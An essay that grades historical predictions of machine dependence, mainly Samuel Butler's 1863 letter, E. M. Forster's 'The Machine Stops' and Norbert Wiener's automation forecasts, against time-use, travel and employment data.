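# How earlier predictions of machine dependence have fared

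## Who made the predictions and how they are scored here

A prediction of machine dependence is a claim that people will come to rely on machines they neither understand nor control. Novelists, mathematicians, social critics and engineers have made such claims since the mid-nineteenth century. Many also predicted consequences specific enough to check, such as factories without workers, forgotten skills, a general breakdown or rule by machines.

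### The predictors

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler applied the theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. Butler, a 27-year-old English writer then living in New Zealand, wrote that people were breeding their own successors and would end up as the machines' domestic animals. The novelist E. M. Forster set his story "The Machine Stops" (1909) among people who live alone in underground rooms while one vast machine supplies all they need. He feared how helpless they would be when it failed.

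Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), warned in 1949 of automatic factories and mass unemployment. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) raised a separate worry, that machines might act too fast for their makers to correct them. He cited Butler and thought the machines of his own day far more hazardous than those Butler knew.

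Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, argued in 1954 that "technique", his word for the pursuit of the most efficient method in every field, was no longer under anyone's control. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared in 1976 that institutions would come to run on programs that nobody understood any longer or could remove. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a narrower and more practical concern in 1983, that an operator who only watches an automatic plant loses the skill needed when the automation fails.

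Several of the predictions date from 1995 to 2000. Programmers and consultants warned that computers which stored years as two digits would misread the year 2000, and the most pessimistic of them expected power, banking and food supplies to fail. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose mail bombs killed three people, wrote in his 1995 manifesto that people would drift into machine rule through many small, separately sensible choices, with no single decision to hand over control. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, forecast in 1999 that people would merge with their machines, and he mostly looked forward to it. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared in 2000 that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines would copy themselves and that no one would be able to stop them.

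### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Later writers often cite these people as if they had all issued one warning. They had at least four outcomes in mind.

*Dependence* means that people cannot stop using a system without serious harm, because the alternatives or skills they would need are gone. *Loss of understanding or skill* means either that no person or group can explain, predict or repair a system in the time available, or that people get worse at a task after a machine takes it over (deskilling). *Collapse* is a failure of a system society depends on, so widespread or long that repairs cannot restore ordinary life. *Machine control* means that machines' decisions prevail and people cannot in practice overrule them. It is a "takeover" if machines seize this control.

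Satellite navigation shows how much these can differ. A courier might have worked from paper maps for ten years before her firm bought navigation units. The firm now gives her 120 stops a day, more than anyone could manage with a map, and has thrown the maps out. She and the firm depend on the system, but she has not lost the skill of reading a map (a younger colleague who never learned is a different case). Engineers can explain how a receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites, and they can predict its errors and fix its faults. When the signal drops for an afternoon, parcels arrive late but nothing worse happens. She also ignores the screen when it directs her into a flooded road.

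Collapse, lost understanding and machine control each need evidence beyond proof of dependence. Dependence does make some of them possible, since a system's failure cannot bring down a society that never relied on it.

### From a sentence to a grade

Scoring starts with the author's original words and ignores later reinterpretations, including the author's own. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count every falsifiable statement about the future of artificial intelligence as a prediction, because people who believe it expect to see different things from people who don't. They extract such statements even from texts that were never meant as forecasts. In his "Chinese room" argument of 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer does not understand anything merely because it behaves like a person, which sets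 no limit on what computers can do. From the intuitions around the argument, they drew the testable claim that the symbol-manipulating AI programs of the day would not succeed.

Anyone extracting testable predictions may be tempted to overstate the claims of people they dislike and understate those of their friends. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that could turn out false, and only later asking whether it is true. They also observe that the testable part of a claim usually rules out less than the original rhetoric seemed to.

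The next step is to note any date. A *dated claim* has a deadline, and once the deadline has passed anyone can mark the claim true or false. The exact wording of the date can change the score. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were told to mark a forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" as false or weakly false, but one of a pandemic "around 2018" as true or weakly true. Old predictions seldom have a date. When the research group Arb scored the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of their predictions had no clear date, according to the blog Cold Takes, and Arb generally used an average time horizon instead. This is sensible for a large collection of short forecasts. With a handful of long arguments, it is better to leave such claims undated, because an average would assign deadlines that the writers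 never set.

Some claims also carry a condition. A *conditional claim* has the form "if A happens, B follows", and it stays untested until A happens. Armstrong and colleagues treat such claims as valid but narrower predictions. One of their examples is that mass unemployment will follow if developers produce an AI which matches human abilities and costs little to duplicate and operate. Employment figures from a year without such a system have no bearing on this, whichever way they point. The claim concerns the probability of B given A,

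P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

and to estimate it one counts the cases in which A occurred and asks in what share of them B came too. A case without A enters neither count. That is why an unmet condition yields neither a hit nor a miss. Elementary logic does class "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, but by that standard "if pigs learn to fly, the sea will boil" is a success already. A forecaster can of course shelter behind a condition that never arrives. If he or she also asserted that the condition would be met, that assertion is a second claim and takes its own grade.

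Before looking at the historical record, the scorer writes down what observation would count for the claim and what would count against it. Only then comes the grade, which takes one of four values:

- **Happened:** the outcome occurred, and by the deadline if the author set one.
- **Partly happened:** some of the outcome occurred, or all of it on a smaller scale than the author described.
- **Did not happen:** the deadline passed without the outcome, or the condition was met and the outcome failed to follow.
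- **Not yet testable:** the deadline lies ahead, the condition remains unmet, or the author gave no deadline and the outcome has not arrived.

This scale favors undated claims. An undated claim can be scored "happened" at any time but almost never "did not happen", because its author can always say it needs more time. A "happened" therefore counts for less on an undated claim than on a dated one.

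Butler's letter is a good first case to score. Near its end, he calls for the destruction of every machine. If a reader objects that this is impossible, he writes, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". He moves from a claim about dependence, that people cannot give up their machines, to one about machine control, that people serve them. These claims need separate grades.

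Butler thought people already depended on machines in 1863, so the prediction scored here is his remark that they were growing more subservient day by day. A society that could give up its machines and live much as before would be evidence against it, and heavy loss of life if people tried would be evidence for it. More than eight billion people, several times the number alive in 1863, now rely on tractors, pumps, refrigerated transport and factory-made fertiliser for their food. A large city would starve within weeks without those things, so the grade is "happened".

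Butler was right, but his prediction was easy to make, so he deserves less credit for it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposes comparing a forecast with what a naive method would have produced, such as extending the existing trend. In an age of railways and steamships, anyone who extended the trend would have foreseen deeper reliance on machinery.

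His claim about control is much bolder. He writes that the time will come when "the machines will hold the real supremacy over the ...". For this to count as fulfilled, people would have to be unable to overrule machines' decisions when they wanted to. As of 2026 people still switch machines off, rebuild them and scrap them. But Butler set no date; he wrote of "the course of ages" and called the outcome simply a question of time. The grade is therefore "not yet testable" and could stay so indefinitely.

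Further back in the letter, Butler says that machines depend entirely on people for the continuance of their kind until they develop reproductive organs. This implies that their dependence on people will end if they ever reproduce without human help. Machines already helped to make machines in 1863, as he noted, and they do far more of it today, but people still mine the ore, run the chip plants and keep the power on. The condition is therefore unmet and the claim untested. But Butler also says on the same page that the breeding of machines will always remain in human hands. It is worth reading the whole letter because a scorer could favor or disfavor Butler by quoting only one of these passages.

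### Four traps

Vague forecasts are harder to score than precise ones, as Muehlhauser shows by comparing old examples of both. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 clearly missed, because the actual figure was near 370. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 cannot be scored so easily, because it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that could pass an IQ test and do nothing else. Muehlhauser allows that a loose forecast can still be judged when every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer, and that is the right test for most of the older warnings about machines. When the readings disagree, graders choose the one that gives the result they hope for. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and 42 percent of the verdicts were favourable,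 while a review that Kurzweil himself commissioned put his score at 102 out of 108.

Readers also remember famous texts for the predictions that came true. The website The Marginalian (2022) describes Butler as "a century and a half ahead of his time", in an essay that links his letter to the algorithms that now choose what people see. Admirers rarely quote the parts of the letter where Butler suggests that watches might drive clocks to extinction, or where he expects the ruling machines to be free of ambition and jealousy and to treat people kindly because they need them. Muehlhauser found that both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting are similarly selective. Believers list a few prescient forecasts, and sceptics list a few absurd ones. Scoring every concrete claim in a text, including the dull ones, partly corrects this bias, but not the bias in which authors were chosen.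 Butler, Forster and the rest are on the list because people still read them, and the forgotten warnings were probably worse.

A warning can also fail because people heeded it, which makes it a *self-defeating prediction*. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, traces the idea to a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert Merton, who listed public predictions among the reasons people fail to foresee the results of their actions. The year 2000 bug is the obvious candidate, since programmers spent years on repairs before the date arrived. But anyone whose prediction failed can make this excuse, so it needs proof that people acted because of the warning and that the harm would have come had they done nothing. Places that ignored the warning provide the best evidence on the second point.

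The grade also depends on how the prediction was worded. "Computers will fail unless we repair them" is conditional, so thorough repairs leave it untested. "Computers will fail" is unconditional, so if computers keep working, what it predicted did not happen, even if the warning was useful.

Finally, a wrong prediction in a story should not count against its author as it would against an economist, since a novelist may describe a world because it is frightening or funny, with no opinion on whether it will come. Asimov disclaimed any gift of prophecy, the magazine Big Issue recalls, and cited his own story "Everest", which predicted that no one would ever climb the mountain and appeared seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had reached the summit. Armstrong and colleagues hold that a story is neither a prediction nor evidence for any particular future, but they do find a conditional claim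 in fiction that can be tested. When characters respond to their circumstances, the author implies that real people in those circumstances would respond in the same way. Readers can therefore ask whether people who can get everything through a machine stop going out, stop meeting one another and forget how the machine works, even if Forster's underground rooms never exist.

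## Forster, 1909: life conducted through one machine

E. M. Forster was thirty and had published three novels when the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* printed "The Machine Stops" in November 1909. Many readers rediscovered the story once they had the internet, and more did during the lockdowns of 2020, when it seemed to describe their daily lives.

### The story and its target

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), nearly all of humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small six-sided room. Buttons bring food, clothing, music, a bath and a bed. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, knows several thousand people and sees them on a round plate she holds. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, calls and asks her to visit him in person. After long reluctance she makes the two-day journey by air-ship. On the way she shuts the blinds against the Himalayas because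 they give her no ideas. Kuno tells her that he climbed to the surface without a permit and saw someone living there before the Machine's repair equipment dragged him back. She thinks he is mad and goes home.

Over the following years the authorities abolish the respirators that people need on the surface, and almost everyone comes to worship the Machine. Then small faults appear, such as gasping sighs in the music and stinking bath water. People complain to one committee, which promises to forward the complaint to another, and they eventually get used to each fault. When beds fail to arrive worldwide, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Later the whole communication system stops without warning, the light and air fail too, and the people underground die, including Vashti and Kuno.

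Forster later called the story "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells", in an introduction that Literary Hub quotes. Critics usually take him to mean *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which Wells imagined a world state where machines do the drudgery and people travel constantly. Forster kept the world state and the machines but expected people to stay in their rooms. The two men therefore disagreed about whether fast travel and easy communication make people go out more or less, which later generations could observe. According to Literary Hub, the aviator Henri Farman's flights in 1908 had also alarmed Forster, who took them as proof that machines would soon do everything.

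Forster's story clearly shows dependence, lost understanding, collapse and the loss of bodily strength. It is less clear that the Machine controls people. Kuno says that people can no longer make the Machine do their will, but human committees still run it, and the plot doesn't require it to have wishes. People drift into dependence without ever deciding on it. The narrator says the Central Committee announced each new development without causing it, and that nobody admitted the Machine was out of hand.

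### Turning the story into claims

The story is set thousands of years from now, so its claims have no deadline. Most are conditional, in the way Armstrong and colleagues look for in fiction: once people can have a thing brought to their rooms, they stop going out for it. Most people in rich countries have met that condition for conversation, music and lectures since the 2010s. Nobody has met it for life as a whole, because no home supplies food, air and surgery without other people coming and going.

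Forster expected people to see and hear anyone on earth from a private room, using a handheld device, and that happened. He also expected one global system to supply every need, and that partly happened. Someone in a large city can order dinner, clothes, a film and a doctor's advice from home, but these come from several companies, and a human courier usually delivers the physical goods.

The claim about second-hand ideas is too vague to grade. In the story, a famous lecturer warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends tenth-hand ones. His colleagues find a lecture on the sea just as stimulating when the lecturer has compiled it from older lectures. If Forster meant that people would learn most of what they know from other people's accounts, that was already true of newspaper readers in 1909. If he meant that they would come to dislike seeing things for themselves, tourism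 is strong evidence against him.

In Forster's story, each worker who maintains the Machine knows his own duties, but nobody understands the whole. Ellul and Weizenbaum later argued the same about real institutions. The repair system then fails along with everything it is supposed to repair. In real outages, this has happened only briefly and on a small scale. No society yet runs on a single machine, so the ending is "not yet testable".

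The claims about visits, gatherings and travel are the most useful ones to score. Forster was specific about them, and statisticians have kept records.

### Meeting other people

In the story people have long since abandoned "the clumsy system of public gatherings", and they never touch one another. The best evidence on how far real life has moved that way comes from diaries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) collected accounts of the whole previous day from about 6,100 Americans. In 2025, 30 percent of them socialized on an average day, down from 38 percent in 2015, and the average time spent socializing fell from 41 minutes to 35. Six weeks of diaries are missing because of a government shutdown that autumn, but Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* (2025) gave the same 30 percent for 2024, so the missing diaries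 probably made little difference. Over twenty years the steepest fall was among people aged 15 to 24, from an hour a day to 35 minutes, according to Pandey's *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (2026).

Forster cared about whom people spent their time with, which these figures do not show. Atalay (2024), in *A twenty-first century of solitude*, measured this from the same diaries, leaving out work, sleep and grooming. American adults spent 43.5 percent of the remaining time alone in 2003 and 48.7 percent in 2019. The share they spent with people from outside their household fell from 21.9 to 17.3 percent.

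The survey counts people as alone if nobody else is physically in the room, even if they are on the phone. By that definition Vashti is alone for nearly her whole life, although she talks to friends all day. Because the figures don't separate people like her from people who have no contact with anyone, Atalay also looked at what people were doing. Most of the growth in time alone was in leisure at home, chiefly television and to a lesser extent video games. Online contact, smaller households and an older population explain part of the rise, but a substantial rise remains after allowing for all of these. Some Americans have replaced company with remote conversation, as Forster expected, but more of the lost company seems to have been replaced by television.

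The change is also slow. Between 2003 and 2019, the share of time Americans spent alone grew by about a third of a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would take roughly another 150 years to reach 100 percent. This is not a forecast, but it gives a sense of how far Americans are from Vashti's isolation. FlowingData's *Who we choose to spend our days with* (2025) finds that just under 60 percent of American adults who are awake between six and seven in the evening are with at least one other person.

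Forster's prediction that people would see less of one another has partly come true, but his prediction that they would stop gathering has not. Stadiums, churches and concert halls still fill up, even though people have been able to watch from home for years.

### Travelling

Forster's air-ships still keep to their timetable, since it is easier to continue the service than to stop it. They arrive empty because fast travel has made every place alike, and people see no point in going to Peking if it is just like Shrewsbury.

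Real airlines have had the opposite problem. In 2025 they filled 83.6 percent of their seats, a full-year record, and could not get new aircraft fast enough, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Passenger traffic, which IATA measures by multiplying passengers by distance flown, rose 5.3 percent that year. IATA's *Annual Review 2026* (2026) puts the number of travellers at nearly five billion, but this counts a person again each time they fly, and many people have never flown.

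The most recent months fit Forster's prediction a little better. Cyprus Mail's *Middle East slump leaves global air travel in third monthly decline* (2026) reports that traffic in October 2026 was 0.3 percent lower than a year earlier. But IATA attributes the decline to disruption in the Middle East and weak domestic markets in the United States and China, and it expects high oil prices and nervous consumers to keep demand uncertain. People who cannot afford or get a flight have not lost the wish to travel. In June, IATA still expected passenger numbers to grow by 2.4 percent in 2026, to 5.1 billion.

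The grade is "did not happen". Forster thought fast travel would make places so alike that people would see little point in going anywhere. The world has had fast travel since the first jet airliners, but Peking is still not enough like Shrewsbury to keep people from making the trip.

### The lockdowns as an experiment

In the spring of 2020, governments told a large part of the world's population to stay at home, when many of them had video calls and home delivery. This created a natural experiment, roughly what a researcher would have set up to study such a life had it been possible and ethical. On 25 March the physicist Sidney Perkowitz, in Nautilus' *Only Disconnect! A Pandemic Reading of E.M. Forster* (2020), described getting by on delivered groceries, video chats and streamed films, and compared this arrangement to the Machine.

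The law and the fear of infection kept people in their rooms during those months, whereas Vashti stays in because she likes it. When Kuno tells her he has been outside, she replies that going out is perfectly legal but not what spiritually minded people do. That people stayed in is therefore not evidence for or against Forster. The useful evidence is what they did once they could go out again, because by then they had months of practice at living through screens, and anyone who preferred it could carry on.

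People returned to flying after 2020, even though video meetings had replaced many business trips for two years or more. IATA's *Industry Statistics* show 4.56 billion passengers in 2019, 1.78 billion in 2020 and an estimated 4.78 billion in 2024, above the previous peak.

Many people did not return to the office full time after the pandemic. In 2025, home working in the United States was still more than 10 percentage points above its pre-pandemic level, and it had risen since 2024 even though employers were ordering staff to return, according to Allwork.Space's *More Americans Worked From Home In 2025, Despite Return-To-Office Push* (2026). Work is the clearest example of an activity that moved online and largely stayed there. Even so, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that on the days they worked, 70 percent of employed people did some or all of their work at the workplace and 35 percent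 did some or all of it at home (some did both). Among workers aged 25 and over, 51 percent of those with a degree did some work at home, compared with 19 percent of those whose education ended with a high school diploma. Living and working from one room is still mostly an option for people who work with information, and it depends on others who drive delivery vans and stock shelves.

In Atalay's figures, time alone outside work rose from 48.7 percent in 2019 to 50.7 percent in 2020, then fell to 49.7 percent in 2022. Time with people from other households did not recover, and was 14.3 percent in 2022 compared with 17.3 percent in 2019. Since time alone had grown by only one point, people must have been spending more of their time with those they lived with. Some of this shift may have been due to lingering caution about infection in 2022. Forster did not predict more time with household members.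 In his story, parents' duties end at the moment of birth and no one shares a room.

Young adults come closer to the isolation in Forster's story. Our World in Data (2025) reports that Americans aged 15 to 29 spent around four hours a day alone in 2010 and six in 2023. The figure rose sharply in the pandemic, and that rise has not reversed. In Britain, men aged 18 to 29 spent about six and a half waking hours a day alone in 2023, two hours more than in 2014–15, according to the Resolution Foundation's *All by myself*. But British women over 60 and men over 70 spent one to one and a half hours less alone than people of the same age had in 2014–15, even though they had access to the same phones and delivery services as the young.

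The Resolution Foundation attributes this more to work than to taste. Solo working nearly tripled, and working from home accounts for two-thirds of the extra hours that people of working age spend working alone. Over-60s spent about an hour more each day on leisure in company, and they increasingly watched screens with others. Young people use screens far more, and diaries probably omit much of that use, so screens may matter more than the figures indicate. But if the availability of remote contact alone made people withdraw, older people should have withdrawn too.

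### The reputation for accuracy

In 2015 the Los Angeles Times' *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* praised the "remarkable precision" of Forster's observations. Perkowitz called the story a remarkably prescient picture of the internet, though he thought Forster might be astonished to learn that the Machine can bring people together. Gabrielle Bellot, writing for Literary Hub during the first wave of the pandemic, was more doubtful. She found the parallels chilling but called Forster's guess absurd and alarmist, and said that during her lockdown in Queens technology was no substitute for the company she missed.

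All three essays choose their examples from the same part of the story.

| Detail in the story | Treatment in the three essays | The world since 1909 |
|---|---|---|
| Live pictures of distant people on a hand-held plate | All three cite it | Billions of people own such a device |
| Lectures to an audience sitting at home | All three cite it | Common, alongside lecture halls |
| Food, music and clothing at the press of a button | The Los Angeles Times and Nautilus cite all three items | Common in cities, with human couriers |
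| Medical treatment by a distant doctor | Only Nautilus cites it | Common for consultations, rare for treatment |
| A machine that writes poetry | None mentions it | Language models do this |
| Air-ships that fly almost empty | All three mention air-ships, none counts a miss | Airlines filled a record share of seats in 2025 |
| Officials who kill strong infants at birth and ration euthanasia | None mentions it | No government does this |
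| Beds of one size all over the world | None mentions it | Shops sell many sizes |

Some of the omissions are embarrassing to Forster, but one, a poetry machine mentioned only in half a sentence about its defective rhymes, is arguably the best guess in the story. Critics writing in 2015 and 2020 had little reason to notice it, though they had more reason to notice the empty air-ships.

Admirers mostly cite the story's devices, and Forster had precedents for those. The telephone was more than thirty years old, and a London company had been sending plays and church services down telephone lines to subscribers since the 1890s. In 1878 George du Maurier had drawn a cartoon for the magazine *Punch* in which a couple at home in London talk to their daughter in Ceylon and watch her on a wide screen above the fireplace. By Muehlhauser's trend test, Forster deserves moderate credit at best for the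 blue plate.

Forster's predictions about social effects were his own contribution, and they have fared worse than his technical ones. His admirers tend to pass over this by treating the accuracy of the plate as evidence that he was right about everything else. The Los Angeles Times article says that Forster's technical foresight matters less than his insight that technology drives people apart. Its evidence is online mobs, trading algorithms that lose money and school tests marked by machine. These may all be bad, but none of them shows that people are growing apart. The time-use diaries would have been better evidence, since they show a modest decline in how often people meet.

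Forster's mistake may have been to treat remote contact purely as a substitute for meeting, when people often use it to arrange to meet. People find each other online and then have dinner, and a video call with a cousin abroad can lead to a booked flight. Even in the story, Vashti makes her one journey because her son calls her on the plate and asks her to come.

### One Machine or many systems

The ending depends on there being only one Machine. Vashti dislikes her bed, which is too large, but complaining is useless because another size would require vast alterations to the system. A single power station in France serves Sumatra. When service declines, people have nothing to compare it with and nowhere else to go, and everyone loses service when the Machine stops.

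Present-day systems are many, and most of them compete. Someone whose video service fails can use another one or pick up the telephone. The protection this gives depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose a person can choose among *n* providers, each of which is down on any given day with probability *p*. If their failures have nothing to do with one another, the chance that all are down together is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. If they also share a component that takes all of them down when it fails, and that happens with probability *q*, the chance becomes

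P(all down) = q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

If three providers are each down one day in a thousand and fail independently, all three will be down together one day in a billion. If they also share a component that fails one day in ten thousand, they will all be down about that often, or a hundred thousand times as often as before. Adding a fourth provider that uses the same component would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from that component.

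Cloud computing, in which firms rent computers and storage from a specialist instead of owning them, has created shared components of this kind. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held a little over 60 percent of the world market in 2025, with Amazon near 30 percent, Microsoft near 20 and Google around 13. The market is far from Forster's single Machine, but it is more concentrated than the choice of apps on a phone suggests. If two rival delivery companies both rent from Amazon, a customer can't get around an Amazon failure by switching between them.

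Market share is only a rough guide to the danger. Each large provider divides its computers among many sites with separate power supplies, so an entire provider seldom goes down at once, though a fault in software that all its sites use can still cause that. Power stations, waterworks and hospitals often keep control computers of their own. But a company that has built its software around one provider's tools may need months to move to another, too long to help during an outage that lasts an afternoon. With planning, such a company can leave Amazon for Microsoft, but going back to its own computers would be much harder, particularly if it has let go the staff who knew how to run them.

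## Wiener, 1949: factories without workers and mass unemployment

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener worked on the mathematics of aiming anti-aircraft guns. A gunner has to fire at where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives, so Wiener needed a way to predict the aircraft's path and correct the prediction as new readings came in. He found that steam engines, ships' steering gear and the human nervous system use the same cycle of acting, measuring the result and adjusting. He made this cycle, known as feedback, central to cybernetics, a field he named in a 1948 book. Much factory work at the time also consisted of feedback, with a worker watching a gauge or cutting tool and making adjustments by hand. Wiener believed electronics could now do this work.

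### The letter to Walter Reuther

In 1949 a large company asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic controls. He refused to advise the company because he did not want to be responsible for the unemployment he thought would follow. But he expected somebody else to suggest the same idea soon, so on 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union, and described the advice he would have given.

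*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) describes a small, cheap, fast computer that takes in readings from photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments as numbers. Its output turns shafts and works other machinery. More instruments measure the position of the shafts and send these readings back to the computer so it can correct its errors. A specialist would have to program the computer for each factory, but manufacturers could mass-produce the machine. Wiener thought this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees" and gave the car assembly line as his example.

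Wiener wrote that a critical situation was bound to arise "under any condition in some ten to twenty years", or between 1959 and 1969, though he called this estimate a guess. He thought large-scale unemployment might come within two years if war forced the country to replace workers who had joined the services.

Wiener offered to support Reuther whether the union chose to help make the machines and keep the profits for labor, or to try to suppress the idea entirely. He had approached unions before, and recalls in *Cybernetics* that one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions, listened sympathetically but could not take the matter further. In 1949 he also wrote an essay on the subject, *The Machine Age*, which lay unpublished in the MIT archives until a scholar found it in 2012.

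His fullest account is in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), which he revised in 1954. He predicted "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labor, and unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slaves must accept their conditions. He again allowed ten to twenty years for the new tools to become established, but less than five if the country fought a major power such as Russia. His precedent was radar, which had taken only about two years to become effective on the battlefield once the war made it urgent. He exempted corner groceries and garages, where the work was too small in scale or too varied to justify a machine. By 1954 he was less pessimistic, having met many managers who understood the danger,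 and he admitted that he was no expert on the economics that the timing depended on.

At a New York dinner for managers in the early 1950s, where Wiener was guest of honor, Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, said that the new machines could replace 78.4 percent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and 16.5 percent of white-collar staff. According to TIME, he expected them to replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years. A manager at Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC, told the same audience that the computer could work out a payroll for 10,000 people in 40 minutes. He was not worried, though, because he thought people had always taken up new tools gradually.

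### What happened to employment

Wiener's comparison with the 1930s makes his forecast easier to check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date* gives U.S. unemployment as 20.1 percent in 1935 and at least 14.3 percent in each of the next four years. The later figures below come from the same agency's *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* (2012). They exclude 14- and 15-year-olds, whom the older figures include, but that cannot explain the wide gap between the two sets of figures.

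| Years | Why they matter | Lowest annual rate | Highest annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–39 | Wiener's comparison | 14.3% | 20.1% |
| 1950–53 | The Korean War | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| 1959–69 | Ten to twenty years after the letter | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| 1970–2011 | After the deadline | 4.0% | 9.7% |

The critical situation did not happen. Wiener never defined it, but no reasonable reading fits a period in which unemployment peaked at 6.7 percent, in 1961, and ended at 3.5 percent. The Vietnam War helped to keep the rate down in the later 1960s, but unemployment was also far below 1930s levels in the years before it. His claim about a worse depression is also rated "did not happen", at least if his ten to twenty years apply to it, whether they start from the book's first edition or from the revision.

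Wiener thought events had proved him right. In August 1963, in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become a vital difficulty of modern society. The unemployment rate that year was 5.7 percent, slightly lower than in 1949, when he wrote to Reuther, and it fell in each of the next three years. Union leaders eventually agreed with him. TIME's *Labor smash the machines* quotes George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, telling the federation's convention that automation was becoming a curse. At the time, 70 million Americans had jobs.

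The Korean War, which began ten months after the letter, only partly tested the two-year claim. The armed forces took in many men, but the United States was not at war with Russia and never ran short enough of labor to start a crash program of automatic factories. Since Wiener's condition was a war that made replacing workers an immediate necessity, the grade is "not yet testable". The limited evidence goes against him. Unemployment fell during the war because the army and the arms makers both wanted people. It jumped to 5.5 percent in 1954, after the armistice, much as he might have expected, but fell to 4.1 percent by 1956.

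Gulick's 7.5 million would have been about one in eight of the 61.2 million people at work in 1953 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1953 to date*). His forecast is hard to score because "replaced" can mean two things. If he meant that machines would take over the tasks of 7.5 million people, many of whom would move to other work, there is no good count to compare it with. If he meant that 7.5 million people would lose their jobs, there is a rough figure. Jonah Sinick reviewed Wiener's forecast for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. His review, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013), quotes a paper according to which more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to automation in a first wave beginning in the 1960s, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. "Partly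 happened" is a generous grade, because that is far fewer than 7.5 million and many of those losses probably came after Gulick's ten years were up.

The same paper dates the decline in American industrial workers to the 1960s, which is too early. Factories employed roughly 13 million people in 1949 and more than 18 million in 1969. The number peaked at about 19.5 million in 1979, though manufacturing's share of all jobs had been shrinking for decades by then. Today the number is roughly back to its 1949 level, but factories produce several times as much. Demand for repetitive labor therefore shrank over several decades rather than ending abruptly, and some of the work went abroad.

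Wiener's prediction of factories without employees has partly come true. A few plants, such as those of the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, can run for days or weeks with nobody on the floor. Car makers use robots to weld and paint, but they still employ thousands of people in final assembly, the part of the factory Wiener had singled out.

Wiener's warning cannot be credited with preventing the mass unemployment he predicted. According to the paper that Sinick quotes, his approaches to the unions never led to the coordinated planning he wanted.

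### Why the jobs survived

Economists have a standard answer to Wiener, and Yudkowsky's *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) illustrates it with hot dogs. Suppose a hot dog takes 2 units of labor and a bun takes 1, and that 30 units of labor make 10 of each. Automation then halves the labor in a hot dog. If customers still want one bun per hot dog, the same workforce can make 15 of each:

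before: (10 × 2) + (10 × 1) = 30

after: (15 × 1) + (15 × 1) = 30

The labor used to make hot dogs falls from 20 units to 15, and the other 5 move to making buns. Nobody is out of work, and everyone eats more. American industry followed roughly this pattern after 1949. Each car or refrigerator took less labor to make, people bought more of them, and employment grew in shops, schools, hospitals and offices.

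The example assumes that all 30 units of labor stay employed, which Wiener doubted. It works only if the displaced workers can make buns, customers want more buns, and no machine makes buns for less than a person can live on. Wiener's point about slave labor is that machines might one day undercut people at everything an ordinary person can do. In the 1950s and 1960s machines were far from doing that, and computers created new occupations, such as programming.

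As work became cheaper, people also wanted more of it done. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that improved with experience, made this point about offices in a review of one of Wiener's papers. Samuel (1981) thought that computers would be displacing more white-collar workers than factory workers if a growing economy had not had an insatiable demand for data processing. Once a company could calculate its payroll in under an hour, it soon found other calculations to run.

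Wiener misjudged which part of factory work would be hard to automate. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he declared the problem of giving machines sense organs "effectively solved". He suggested guiding a drill or riveter by marking the metal with spots of paint for a photoelectric cell to find, and he was sure any competent engineer could think of a dozen other ways. But a worker who fits cables in a car has to pick a limp wire out of a bin, thread it past whatever is in the way and feel whether the clip has caught. Samuel says that in the early 1950s most people, Wiener included, failed to see how hard it would be to connect computers to the real world. Even menial factory tasks depend on vision, which engineers were only beginning to reproduce in 1981.

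Adoption was also slower and more expensive than Wiener expected. He thought that a computer that could run a factory would cost a few thousand dollars once manufacturers made it in moderate numbers, and that programming it would be largely a one-time job. The microprocessor, which eventually made control computers cheap enough to put in almost any machine, came out in 1971, two years after his deadline. Even then, a manufacturer had to rebuild the production line around the new equipment and reprogram that equipment when the product changed, so an owner whose existing plant still made money could reasonably wait.

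### Was he wrong or only early?

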